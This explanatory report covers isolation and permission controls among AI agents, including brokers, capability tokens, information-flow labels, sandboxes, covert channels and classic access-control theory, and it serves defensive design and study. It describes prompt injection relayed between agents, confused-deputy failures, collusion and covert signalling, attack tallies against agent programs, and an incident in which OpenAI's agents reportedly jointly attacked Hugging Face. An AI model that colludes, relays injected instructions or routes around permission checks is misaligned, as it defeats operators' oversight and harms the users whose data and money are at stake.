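# Isolation and permission rules for interaction among AI agents

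## What isolation and permission rules for AI agents are

Isolation and permission rules for AI agents restrict contact among AI systems that carry out tasks for an organisation. They specify which agents may exchange messages, share files or act on each other's work. Organisations already restrict staff in similar ways, by limiting each role's access to what the job requires and by stopping one person from both requesting and approving a payment. The subject became prominent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, supposedly isolated from one another during a security evaluation, jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

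### Terms and an example

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with limited human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. Many copies of one design can run at the same time. Each copy has its own working context and counts as a separate agent, so an organisation can have hundreds of agents after designing only one.

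A firm might run three AI agents. The payroll agent reads salaries and bank details and prepares the monthly payments. The scheduling agent draws up shifts and records hours. The customer-facing agent answers the public through a chat window on the firm's website. The payroll agent needs the recorded hours, and the customer-facing agent needs to know which appointments are free, so both need to communicate with the scheduling agent but not with each other.

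Isolation is an arrangement meant to make it impossible for one agent to communicate with or affect another. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly. It describes five boundaries, which separate an agent from users, tools, the execution of its actions, the outside environment and other agents. This report is concerned with the last of these.

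A permission is a rule, checked by a program outside the model, that allows or denies an agent an action or contact. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "do not discuss salaries", is not a permission in this sense, because nothing outside the model enforces it. Models do not always follow such instructions. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarising meetings for several parties leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, despite explicit privacy instructions in their prompts.

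A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what an agent can reach. A payroll agent's sandbox might contain the payroll database and a connection to the bank, but no web access.

A channel is anything that lets one agent's action change what another agent observes. A message queue that the firm sets up between scheduling and payroll is a sanctioned channel. If two agents start leaving notes for each other in a staff calendar, they are using an unsanctioned channel, which the firm neither intended nor allowed. A covert channel is an unsanctioned channel that uses a resource nobody designed to carry messages, such as the timing of actions.

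The definition has to be this wide because messages are only a small part of what passes between agents. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) tracks seven channels: messages between agents, shared memory, tool inputs, tool results, visible reasoning and logs, files agents produce, and the final answer to the user. Only messages and reads from shared memory are recorded with a recipient, so a rule about who may contact whom has no recipient to check on the other channels.

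### From no contact to open contact

An operator can choose among several regimes. In one, all permitted messages must pass through a broker, a service that can check and log them.

| Regime | How it would work in the firm | Cooperation lost |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | A clerk copies the hours from the scheduling agent to the payroll agent | All of it, plus the clerk's time |
| One-way contact | Scheduling sends hours to payroll, which cannot reply | Questions and corrections |
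| Listed partners through a broker | Scheduling exchanges messages with each of the other two; payroll and the customer-facing agent have no link | Help from any agent not on the list, and some speed |
| Shared board | All three read and write the same page | Private exchanges between two agents |
| Open contact | Any agent writes to any other | None |

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a proposal for networks of agents that belong to one person, gives the owner seven settings for each agent, including receive-only, send-only and fully isolated. An isolated agent keeps working and can still reach its owner. Connected agents may communicate, but they may not read each other's complete memory, take each other's credentials or change each other's goals.

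The direction of contact matters, and researchers show it with an arrow. In *Illusion* (2026), a paper on hiding the layout of agent networks, an arrow from one agent to another means that the second can receive messages from the first. Suppose the firm draws an arrow from the customer-facing agent to scheduling and another from scheduling to payroll. Words that a stranger typed into the chat window can then reach payroll in two steps, even though no arrow connects the customer-facing agent to payroll directly. A rule about pairs of agents controls only direct contact, while what reaches an agent depends on all the paths that lead to it.

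The number of possible links grows quickly as agents are added. Each of *n* agents can link to *n* − 1 others, and each link joins two agents, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links. Three agents have 3, ten have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. If each direction needs its own permission, a hundred agents require 9,900 decisions. A broker needs only one connection per agent, or 100, and lets the operator monitor them all in one place.

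The broker leaves the list of who may contact whom as long as before, so operators shorten it by grouping agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises customers to define public, internal and privileged zones and to document the permitted paths between them. The example firm would put its customer-facing agent in the public zone, its scheduling agent in the internal zone and its payroll agent in the privileged zone. It would then have only three pairs of zones to decide on, however many agents it added, but the same rules would apply to every agent in a zone.

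A shared board also saves the operator from building links between agents, but a mistake on it reaches every reader. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work side by side. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a second agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Agents that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for the list for four days while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

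### Why operators restrict contact, and what it costs them

Suppose a visitor types instructions for the agent into the chat window instead of a question. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the customer-facing agent can message the payroll agent, it may pass the instructions on, and the payroll agent, which has permission to pay, may carry them out. Reid and colleagues call this last step a confused deputy failure, in which an agent with a permission uses it on behalf of one without it. They argue that language models are especially prone to this because developers do not generally train them to question the authority behind a prompt. Containing a compromised agent is therefore the usual first reason for isolation. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, which offers guidance for banks, recommends separate execution environments and memory so that the compromise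 or malfunction of one agent cannot systematically affect the rest. Cutting the link between the two agents also blocks legitimate requests, so an employee who asks in the chat window when wages will arrive gets no answer.

Data needs protection even when there is no attacker. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 485 scenarios in which an agent legitimately receives a private value and then coordinates with others to finish a task. With only the original two agents, there was no third agent to receive a leak. In larger arrangements, disclosure to the added agents rose as high as 52.2%, while a measure that ignores who receives the value stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. Leakage also varied 150-fold depending on the software framework alone, so a map of permitted links is not enough to predict leaks.

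In the same experiments, blanket redaction, which strips private values from every message, preserved 20.5% of the disclosures that recipients were entitled to. A filter that first checked who would receive the message preserved 94.1%. The two let through almost the same share of what they should have stopped (28.3% for redaction, 29.25% for the filter), so much of the lost cooperation came from restricting messages without regard to the recipient. The scenarios clearly defined who could see what, and a real firm would have to write those definitions first.

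A third reason is to keep evaluations independent. A firm that asks two agents to check the same payslip, or a developer that tests a hundred copies of a model at once, wants each answer to count as separate evidence. Contact between the agents makes their answers less independent. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which one persuasive adversary in a group debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Isolation prevents agents from copying each other, but it gives less independence than it seems to, because agents built on similar models make similar mistakes. Reid and colleagues also cite a comparison of over 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Isolation also makes agents repeat each other's work, since none can pass on what it has found.

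The last reason is collusion, in which agents cooperate to benefit on their tasks against the intentions of the people who set those tasks. If the firm scores both scheduling and payroll on how few payslips employees dispute, the two agents might settle on recording hours in whatever way draws the fewest questions. Closing the channel between them prevents an open agreement but not tacit collusion, in which each agent adapts to what it observes the other doing. Reid and colleagues point to German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after sellers adopted pricing algorithms (not language models) that could not communicate with each other.

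Limiting the messages agents can exchange also limits ordinary coordination, which uses the same messages. As a middle course, Reid and colleagues favour fixed forms instead of free text, which leave less room for a private understanding between agents and can even improve cooperation. In their example, a booking agent guessed the departure airport wrongly when a prose request left it out, but stopped and asked for it when it was missing from a form. They also cite a study that traced about one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents. Some of those agents had withheld information or failed to ask for clarification, so the finding supports improving contact between agents as much as reducing it.

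### One owner, several owners and the open internet

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. In the simplest setting, one organisation owns all the agents. The example firm can set every permission, read every log and shut down any of its three agents, but it may not have planned the connections between them. Industry representatives told Reid and colleagues in mid-2026 that few organisations deliberately connect their agents, apart from coding tools that start helper agents for parts of a job. Different employees' agents instead interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, where nobody may have thought to set a rule.

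The scheduling agent might also arrange temporary staff with an employment agency's agent. The two agents then have different owners, who can agree by contract on the format of messages, the meaning of "confirmed" and how to handle disputes. The firm can still check everything its own agent sends and receives, but it cannot see how the agency configured the other agent or what that agent does with the data afterwards. Each side's logs cover only its own side unless both agreed to keep a joint record. The firm also cannot undo a booking on its own once the agency has acted on it.

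On the open internet there is not even a contract. The customer-facing agent may deal with a shopper's agent, or with something hostile, and have no reliable way to tell which. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 prompt-injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for agents. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) advises organisations in this position to assume their agent might be attacked and to limit what it can access inside the organisation. Reid and colleagues see two options. An organisation can narrow its agent's tools and goals until the agent can do little harm, which also makes it less useful, or it can join voluntary identity and reputation schemes, which they consider largely immature.

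Control weakens from one setting to the next because a permission binds only agents in an environment that the rule-maker runs. The firm's own checks work as well on the open internet as in-house, but they cover a shrinking share of the agents involved. An essay from SIPRI, a peace-research institute in Stockholm, similarly argues that operators may be able to contain unexpected group behaviour among a few agents with discrete tasks, but will find this much harder across different sets of systems. The essay offers no measurements to support this. A firm can also move into the open-internet setting without deciding to, as when a customer sends an agent to use its public chat window.

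### Enforcement, evasion and upkeep

Whether restrictions last is really three questions, and evidence on one of them says little about the others.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) describes experiments on enforcing such rules, which separately varied which messages arrive, which authorisations pass and which actions a tool carries out. When every action had to pass a check, invalid authorisations failed by construction. However, a compromised agent with the right to sign could still supply a false claim that satisfied the policy. In the firm, a check can guarantee that the customer-facing agent never approves a payment, but not that the hours the scheduling agent signs for are true. The tasks were synthetic, so the experiments don't show how often working systems would fail.

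Circumvention means reaching a forbidden result by a route the rules failed to block. Saying that an agent "tries" to do this describes its behaviour without claiming intent or understanding, which is also how Reid and colleagues use words such as "plan" and "collude". An attempt can fail, in which case a log of refused requests records attempted evasion of a rule that held. Data can also reach the wrong agents without any attempt at evasion, as happened through routine coordination in Ogundoyin and Ikram's scenarios. Whether an agent tries to get round a rule may also depend on its circumstances, in particular whether it is idle (running, with no task to do) or blocked (holding a task, with no permitted way to complete it).

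Tests of agents cannot settle whether operators keep the rule in force, because that depends on people. Every restriction described above has drawbacks, which give managers a standing reason to relax it. Where a rule depends on human approval, Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests make reviewers less careful until they approve by reflex. They suggest limiting how many requests each person reviews, and planting known errors among the requests to see how many the reviewers catch. If a firm does neither, its staff may have stopped applying the rule months ago.

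## How the rules are enforced

The example firm wants its payroll agent to exchange messages with the scheduling agent but have no contact with the customer-facing agent. It can write that rule into the prompts, check it whenever an agent uses a tool, check it in a broker, or build it into the machines and network the agents run on. Each layer catches some violations that the others miss.

### From the prompt to the network

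An instruction in the prompt needs no extra software. It prevents contact that an agent didn't know was forbidden, but it relies on the model following it every time. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four open-source agent programs that keep some of their security guidance in prompts, and notes that anything the model reads later can override that guidance. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) cites tests of 12 defences that rely on training, prompting or filtering a model. Attackers who adapted to each defence broke all 12, with success rates above 90%. Those tests involved deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often an agent breaks an instruction when it isn't under attack.

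A permission check works on a different principle. A model cannot act by itself. It produces the name of a tool and some arguments, and a surrounding program runs the tool, so that program can also refuse. Guerin and Guerin built a gate of this kind. It first looks for the tool on the agent's list. It then compares the tool's impact (0 for reading, 1 for writing, 2 for deleting) with a ceiling set by whoever started the task. Finally it asks an outside service whether this user may touch this particular resource, and it treats silence as a refusal. In symbols, a call to tool *t* with arguments *p* for user *u* runs only if

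*t* ∈ *S*, *I*(*t*, *p*) ≤ min(*σ*, *c*) and *C*(*t*, *p*, *u*) = allow,

where *S* is the list of tools, *I* the impact, *σ* the ceiling for the task, *c* any lower cap on that tool and *C* the outside service's answer. If the firm starts its payroll agent every night with a ceiling of 0, the agent can read the recorded hours but cannot pay anyone, whatever a prompt injection tells it.

The gate is reliable only if every action passes through it and the declared impacts are right. Both conditions are least likely to hold for general tools such as a command line, which can list files or delete them. Guerin and Guerin's gate estimates a command's impact by matching patterns in its text, which can miss a harmful command. Pirch and colleagues add that if an installed extension can replace a trusted tool with another program, the gate keeps approving the tool's name even though that name now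 runs the other program.

A broker applies the same idea to messages. It blocks messages to partners that are not on the list, but this works only if the agents have no other channel. A note that one agent leaves in the staff calendar, for example, would bypass the broker. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) divides existing multi-agent systems into those that broadcast messages to all agents and those that let agents write to each other directly. A firm with a broadcast system has to change how it delivers messages before a list of permitted pairs can work.

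Separate computing environments close some of those side routes. A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network connections but shares the host's operating system with other containers. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, so a flaw in one agent's operating system does not directly expose agents in other virtual machines. FINOS recommends a container for each type of agent and virtual machines for critical agents, with separate databases, caches and temporary files. If a firm separated its agents only by type, a hundred copies of the scheduling agent would still run in one environment, along with any files they share.

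These environments fail where the operator has deliberately connected them, for example to the same database, or where the sandbox covers only some of the agent's actions. In Pirch and colleagues' study, the program IronClaw ran tools in a sandbox when the agent called them directly, but not when the agent called them through an outside tool server. Nvidia's wrapper NemoClaw put the whole agent inside a sandbox and avoided most of that problem.

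Network segmentation divides the machines into groups and allows traffic between them only on listed routes. It can block a direct connection even when the tool making it bypassed the gate. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* warns that segmentation does not verify who is calling, so any agent that can reach another's address may be able to pose as that agent's coordinator. Segmentation also cannot separate two agents that use the same permitted service. If the payroll and customer-facing agents may both connect to the firm's chat platform, the network allows both connections, and only a check inside the platform can keep the agents apart.

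### One message through a broker

Suppose the payroll agent finds no hours for employee 212 in week 40 and needs to query the scheduling agent about them. It sends its query to the broker.

The broker first identifies the sender by checking a cryptographic credential that the hosting platform issued to the running program. It ignores any name in the message itself. It then looks up whether payroll may send this kind of query to scheduling. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* separates this right to deliver a message from the authority to approve anything and from access to a tool. The firm could let payroll ask about hours freely and still require signatures from two of three designated credential holders before anyone changes the hours.

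The broker next checks the message's content, most simply by comparing it with a schema, a fixed list of the fields it may contain. If the schema for an hours query allowed only an employee number, a week and one of four reason codes, the broker would reject a query that included a salary or a paragraph of free text. *LLM-X* (2026), a design for exchanges between personal agents, puts such a check in a gateway before delivery. The proxy in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) also enforces rules about the exchange as a whole, for example by rejecting an offer that refers to a deadline that has already passed. Neither kind of check can detect whether two agents have given the permitted codes a private meaning, a problem covered by the theory of covert channels.

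The broker then labels the query with its verified sender, marks it as data rather than an instruction, and delivers it. These labels are useful mainly to the software around the scheduling agent because current models, as Pirch and colleagues point out, cannot reliably separate data from instructions.

Last, the broker logs the sender, recipient, content and its decision for every message, including those it refuses. The log is only useful if the agents cannot alter it. Most of the agent programs that Pirch and colleagues looked at keep a simple log file that a malicious extension can overwrite. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages that carry their own evidence, uses a separate signing service that holds all the keys and records every tool call in an append-only log that the agent cannot write to.

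The scheduling agent now replies that employee 212 worked 38 hours and that the shift manager approved them. Because this reply can pass every check and still be false, under *PCM* it would carry the log records of the time-clock reading and of the manager's approval. Payroll would check that the approval covers this employee and this week. The records would show that the scheduling agent read the time clock, but not that the clock was right.

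*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) tested a pipeline against false approvals. A research agent retrieved a document containing a fabricated approval, and a validating agent judged the summary without being told where it came from. The final agent could act only with a signed, single-use token for that task and after a separate policy check. In the main experiments, the policy matched the correct answer for each test task. The 0% rate of unsafe actions therefore shows only that the pipeline enforced the policy it was given, as the paper acknowledges. A firm would have to write its policy without knowing the correct answers in advance.

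### Access lists, capabilities and delegation

The broker's lookup used an access list, which names the agents that may use each resource. The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants its use. With a capability, the guard checks only the token that the caller presents, whereas an access list requires the guard to identify the caller.

Access lists and capabilities can produce different results when one agent acts for another. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The user has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does. An access list that checks only the agent's name allows the query, which is the confused deputy failure. If the agent had to use a capability token supplied by the user, it could not open the database, because the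 user has no token for it. This works only if the designers make the agent use the requester's token for the requester's tasks. If the agent falls back on its own token, the same failure occurs. Access lists are easier to review and revoke, since the operator can see in one place who has access and remove a name, while somebody has to keep track of tokens once agents have passed them on.

Capabilities let an agent delegate only part of its authority. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a broker that supports this. In the firm, the payroll manager might issue a token, valid until the end of the month, that lets the payroll agent read October's hours and salaries and pay staff. The agent starts a helper to look for missing hours and asks the broker to exchange the token for a weaker one. The new token covers only October's hours, expires after an hour and works only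 for the helper's verified program. A cryptographic signature covers these conditions, so removing one invalidates the token. The helper can pass on a narrower token but not a broader one. If *A*₀ is the set of actions that the manager granted, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the sets at the next two steps, then *A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀. Cancelling the manager's grant also cancels every token derived from it.

Dantuluri and Sundi ran 2,000 random scenarios in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised helper with a copy of a general credential could reach all 8,100, while one with a narrowed token could reach 1.5 on average. These numbers follow largely from the set-up, because the general credential grants access to everything and the narrowed token only to what the subtask requires. The attacks on the broker are more informative. Eleven kinds of attack failed, and the broker accepted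 none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. As the designers expected, an attacker who could pose as the rightful program was able to use a stolen token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so speed is no reason to go without a broker. Dantuluri and Sundi both work for a company that sells a related product, and they have not released the code they tested.

Narrowing a token also cannot prevent misuse of the permissions an agent needs for its job. The payroll agent has to be able to pay people, so an attacker who controls it can pay them the wrong amounts within the limits of the grant.

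### Rules about where information came from

Access lists and capabilities determine whether an agent may have something, but they do not track what the agent does with it afterwards. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of an agent that needs a secret key to upload software to one address. A rule that lets the agent read the key cannot stop it from sending the key elsewhere. The same problem arises when the payroll agent reads bank details.

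Information-flow control attaches a label to data and carries it along as programs combine and pass on the data. In Siu and colleagues' version, the label records the data's sources, and a message may be sent only if the permission (*s*, *d*) exists for every source *s* and every destination *d*. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) instead label data with its permitted readers, and combined data may be read only by those permitted to read every input. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both.

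Suppose the firm lets its booking calendar go to all three agents, its time records to scheduling and payroll, and its salary file to payroll and the bank. Each rule is reasonable by itself. Together they have these effects:

| What an agent wants to send | What it has read | Destination | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded hours | Calendar, time records | Payroll | Yes |
| Query about a missing shift | Time records, salary file | Scheduling | No, because the salary file may not go there |
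| Free appointments | Calendar, time records | Customer-facing agent | No, because time records may not go there |
| Wages to pay | Time records, salary file | Bank | No, because time records may not go there |

Three of the four transfers fail, including the payment that the payroll agent exists to make. The query about employee 212, which the broker allowed, now also fails if the payroll agent opened the salary file before sending it. The query contains no salary, but anything in a model's context can influence its output, and the system cannot reliably show that a given sentence was not influenced by a given source. The cautious default is to give each output the labels of everything the model has read. Labels then accumulate until every piece of data carries all of them, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion.

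To recover the lost work, the firm can let time records go to the bank, though the rule would then also let through complete timesheets. It can instead have a person approve the release of only the wage totals. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model's explanation can point to evidence for a decision about release but cannot authorise the release by itself. The firm can also divide the task so that a helper that never sees salaries asks about missing shifts. A related technique keeps sensitive or untrusted text in a sealed variable. The main agent can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, and a second model, with no tools of its own, answers questions about the content.

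Labels can record trustworthiness as well as secrecy. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes the two: secret data should not reach unauthorised readers, and untrusted data should not influence actions that need reliable inputs. Anything derived even partly from untrusted data counts as untrusted. This stops a stranger's words from passing from the chat window through scheduling to payroll. It also means that once the scheduling agent has read a booking request from the public, the hours it sends are untrusted, and payroll cannot pay wages based on them without a person's approval.

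Kolluri and colleagues report that such rules have cut the share of tasks completed by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted prompt injections. They consider the comparison unfair to the rules, because agents that follow them may not ask a person for help, while a person would supposedly approve every action of the other agents. They also show how to reduce the number of approvals needed. If an untrusted email lists ten jobs, a person can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. Their figures depend on correct labels and concern single agents.

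Labels are harder to maintain when data moves between agents. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES, the labelling system that Kolluri and colleagues built on, with a new tracker called NeuroTaint. In 30 cases where data crossed from one session or agent to another, FIDES caught 5 and NeuroTaint caught 28. FIDES also raised false alarms in 94 of 140 control cases in which no data had flowed, while NeuroTaint raised one. The comparison comes from NeuroTaint's developers, but it suggests that cautious labelling can produce many false alarms and still lose track of data when one agent hands over to another. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that existing methods slow agents down considerably and that the field lacks principled rules for safely relaxing labels.

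### What to tell an agent that was refused

When a check fails, the operator must decide what to return to the agent. Guerin and Guerin argue for a generic error, so in their system a forbidden call looks the same to the agent as a broken one. In most agent programs, the reason for a refusal enters the model's context, where the model can use it to rephrase the command, try another tool or find the limits of its permissions. With a generic error, the operator can still log the reason.

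Kolluri and colleagues instead tell the agent the rules in advance. Their agent knows the label on its own context and which tools that label blocks, so it can finish work that requires a clean context before reading untrusted material. On AgentDojo, it outperformed FIDES by up to 9% in tasks completed without human approval and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. In most failed runs, the agent repeatedly attempted actions that the policy did not permit. The negotiation proxy described above also returns an error so that the sender can correct the message.

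The disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions about the model. Kolluri and colleagues trust the model that makes the plan and distrust the data it reads, while Guerin and Guerin assume that an attacker may have taken control of the model. Guerin and Guerin measured speed and task completion, but did not test whether a generic error reduces circumvention. Their design gives some reason to doubt that it does, because when a call fails, even because of a rule, a repair step looks for different arguments or a substitute tool. Each substitute must also pass the gate, but the agent gets no sign that it should stop looking.

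An operator could explain a refusal based on a complete list of permitted partners, because knowing the list does not give an agent another route. If the refusal came from a filter for suspicious patterns, the operator could withhold the reason, since an agent that knows the pattern can avoid it.

### What existing agent software isolates

Few of these mechanisms are on by default. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. They looked for eight features, including narrower permissions at each delegation, credentials that work only for their rightful holder, and checks outside the model. None of the three frameworks had any of the eight by default. The protocol had short-lived credentials and partial versions of five other features, but it did not narrow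 permissions from one agent to the next. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so the result shows what is left to developers. The evidence is uneven because Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent but only read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and the written specification for the protocol.

Pirch and colleagues attacked four working personal assistant programs that run on a user's own computer, including OpenClaw, the most popular. They tried 16 attacks under recommended settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

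| Program | Design | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Rewritten for security | 7 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Minimal code | 7 | 1 |

All four let one user extract data from another user's session, and all four could be made to send messages to outsiders. NemoClaw's sandbox stopped four of the five attacks on the host computer but none of the five on the boundaries between users, tools and stored memory inside it. A sandbox around a group of agents protects what is outside it but does not keep the agents apart from one another. Because the attacks came from outsiders and malicious extensions, they measure how strong the barriers are, but not how often an agent would test them unprompted.

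Research has the same gap as the software. Jing and colleagues, who surveyed work available up to June 2026, found fairly mature tests for attacks that arrive through users or outside content, but much less systematic work on isolation between agents and on checks between a decision and its execution. Several of the more complete designs exist only as written proposals. Siu and colleagues' rule needs a function that reliably identifies the sources of any text a model produces, but they say real systems can only approximate this function. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* describes a policy engine that denies everything by default and a broker that issues short-lived credentials, but reports no implementation of either.

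## What theory says about keeping agents apart

Even if the firm installed every check described above, there would be theoretical limits on how far it could keep its agents apart. Computer scientists found several of these limits in the 1970s, when many users' programs shared one machine. Most of their results apply to any program, including AI agents, regardless of what happens inside the model.

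### Confinement and covert channels

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer wants the result but doesn't want the program's owner to get the data. Ordinary access rules cannot prevent this, because the program needs the data to do its job. The customer may never find out about a leak, which, unlike a wrong result, is usually not visible. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

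He divided the possible leaks into storage, legitimate and covert channels. Storage channels are files and other storage that the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels have a proper purpose but can carry extra information, as when the amount on the program's bill encodes some of the customer's data. His example of a covert channel is the program's effect on how busy the machine is, which a second program can observe.

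Total isolation, in which the program calls no other program, would confine it. Lampson considered this "quite impractical", because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak information, as can a program's use of a shared processor or disk. To isolate its payroll agent completely, the firm would have to run it on separate hardware and cut it off from every service that another agent uses, including the time records it needs.

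Lampson's alternative was masking, in which the customer determines everything that the program puts into legitimate and covert channels. In the hours query from the previous section, if the payroll agent can choose among four reason codes, each query can carry two bits of hidden information (a bit is one yes-or-no choice). A free choice among 512 employee numbers adds nine more. The firm could remove those nine by having an ordinary program pick which missing records to ask about. Masking a covert channel is harder, because the system has to make the program's visible behaviour follow a preset pattern, for example by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. Lampson expected this to take substantial resources. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels instead, which would take fewer resources.

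A covert channel is easier to reduce than to remove. Information theory shows that if one program has any effect on what another observes, however faint, a suitable code can get a message through reliably. Noise and delay lower the rate, but it falls to zero only if there is no effect at all. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, while closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. To eliminate timing channels, a system would have to show each program a clock that depended only on that program's own activity. It was unclear whether this could work, since users can also tell the time from outside the system. An agent with web access can also get the time from outside.

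Limiting the capacity of a covert channel protects large databases much better than it prevents coordination. A salary of up to about a million euros fits in 20 bits, so a channel that carries one bit a minute would take 20 minutes to send one salary and almost three days to send the salaries of 200 employees. A signal to start something the agents had already planned would take one minute. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents in separate sandboxes could communicate when asked to, but this is not evidence that they would do so unasked.

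### Predicting where permissions can spread

Covert channels go around the rules. The rules themselves can also have consequences that the operator did not foresee, particularly if agents can pass permissions on. Computer scientists study this with an access matrix, a table with a row for each agent and a column for each thing it might act on. Part of the firm's matrix might look like this:

| | Time records | Salary file | Scheduling agent |
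|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll agent | read | read | send message |
| Scheduling agent | own, read, write | none | none |
| Customer-facing agent | none | none | send message |

Each row of the access matrix corresponds to one agent's capabilities, and each column is the access list for one resource. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, added rules for changing the matrix. Each rule checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights, or creates or removes agents and files. For example, a rule might let a file's owner give any other agent the right to read it.

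Harrison and colleagues call a matrix safe for a given right if no sequence of permitted changes can put that right into a cell that lacked it. Almost every matrix would count as unsafe under this definition, because an owner can usually share its own files. They therefore advise removing the agents that the operator trusts before running the test, so that it covers only whether the untrusted agents could spread the right among themselves.

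They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system of rules. The proof uses the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build an access matrix that imitates any such machine:

1. One agent stands for each cell of the tape, and each agent owns the next, which keeps the cells in order.
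2. A right that the agent holds over itself stands for the symbol in its cell. A further right marks the machine's current position and state.
3. Each step of the machine becomes a rule that deletes the old rights and enters the new ones. When the machine needs more tape, a rule creates another agent.
4. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state.

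An algorithm that decided safety for every system could predict whether any given Turing machine will reach its final state, which mathematicians had already proved impossible. Harrison and colleagues also showed that, for one fixed set of rules, no algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix.

Despite this result, an operator may be able to prove that a particular arrangement is safe. If only people can change the firm's matrix, the agents cannot spread any right, and the firm can tell from the matrix whether the arrangement is safe. This is harder when agents can create helpers and give them permissions, as many current agent programs allow. Limiting the number of agents makes the question decidable in principle, but Harrison and colleagues showed that answering it would probably still take exponential time.

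Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, one of which several textbooks had copied. The errors don't change the main result, that whether a right can leak is undecidable in general. They also noticed that the word "before" is ambiguous in the definition of a leak. Under the original definition, a right leaks even if an agent had it at the start, lost it and then got it back. An operator that suspends an agent's access for maintenance and later restores it would therefore cause a leak. Tripunitara and Li prefer to compare each later access matrix with the starting one, and they proved that this version of the question is also undecidable.

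### Rules that an algorithm can check

An operator who wants a checkable system has to restrict the rules. Bishop (1988), in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, reviews several restrictions, which appear here with those from the 1976 paper:

| Restriction on the rules | Can an algorithm decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| They never delete anything, and each tests for at most two rights | No |
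| They never delete anything, and each tests for one right | Yes |
| Each makes a single change to the matrix | Yes |
| They never create agents or files | Yes, but probably only in exponential time |
| A new agent never has more rights than its creator, and creation cannot run in a circle | Yes |
| Take-grant | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

Some of these restrictions are too strict for real use. For example, if each rule can make only one change, no rule can both create a file and give its creator access to it. The restriction on new agents is more practical and resembles the narrowing tokens described in the previous section. It would let the payroll agent create helpers with part of its authority, as long as no helper could create another payroll agent.

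Take-grant systems represent the matrix as a graph of agents and files, with an arrow for each right. An agent with a "take" right over another can acquire any right the other has. An agent with a "grant" right over another can give it any of its own rights. Agents may also create new agents and files, and drop rights they hold. If take or grant arrows connect a group of agents, in either direction, any right one of them holds can reach all the others as long as they cooperate. An algorithm therefore only needs to look for certain paths in the graph. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives a fast method for this, which works even when agents can create others without limit.

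*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) works out when an agent can obtain a right even though no original holder grants it, and shows how to calculate the smallest number of agents that must act for a right to reach a given agent. An operator has more chances to notice a transfer that needs five agents than one that a single compromised agent can carry out. Take-grant analysis is fast because the rules are fixed in advance, but those rules cannot express a requirement such as two signatures before anyone changes the recorded hours.

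### What a relay adds to pairwise permissions

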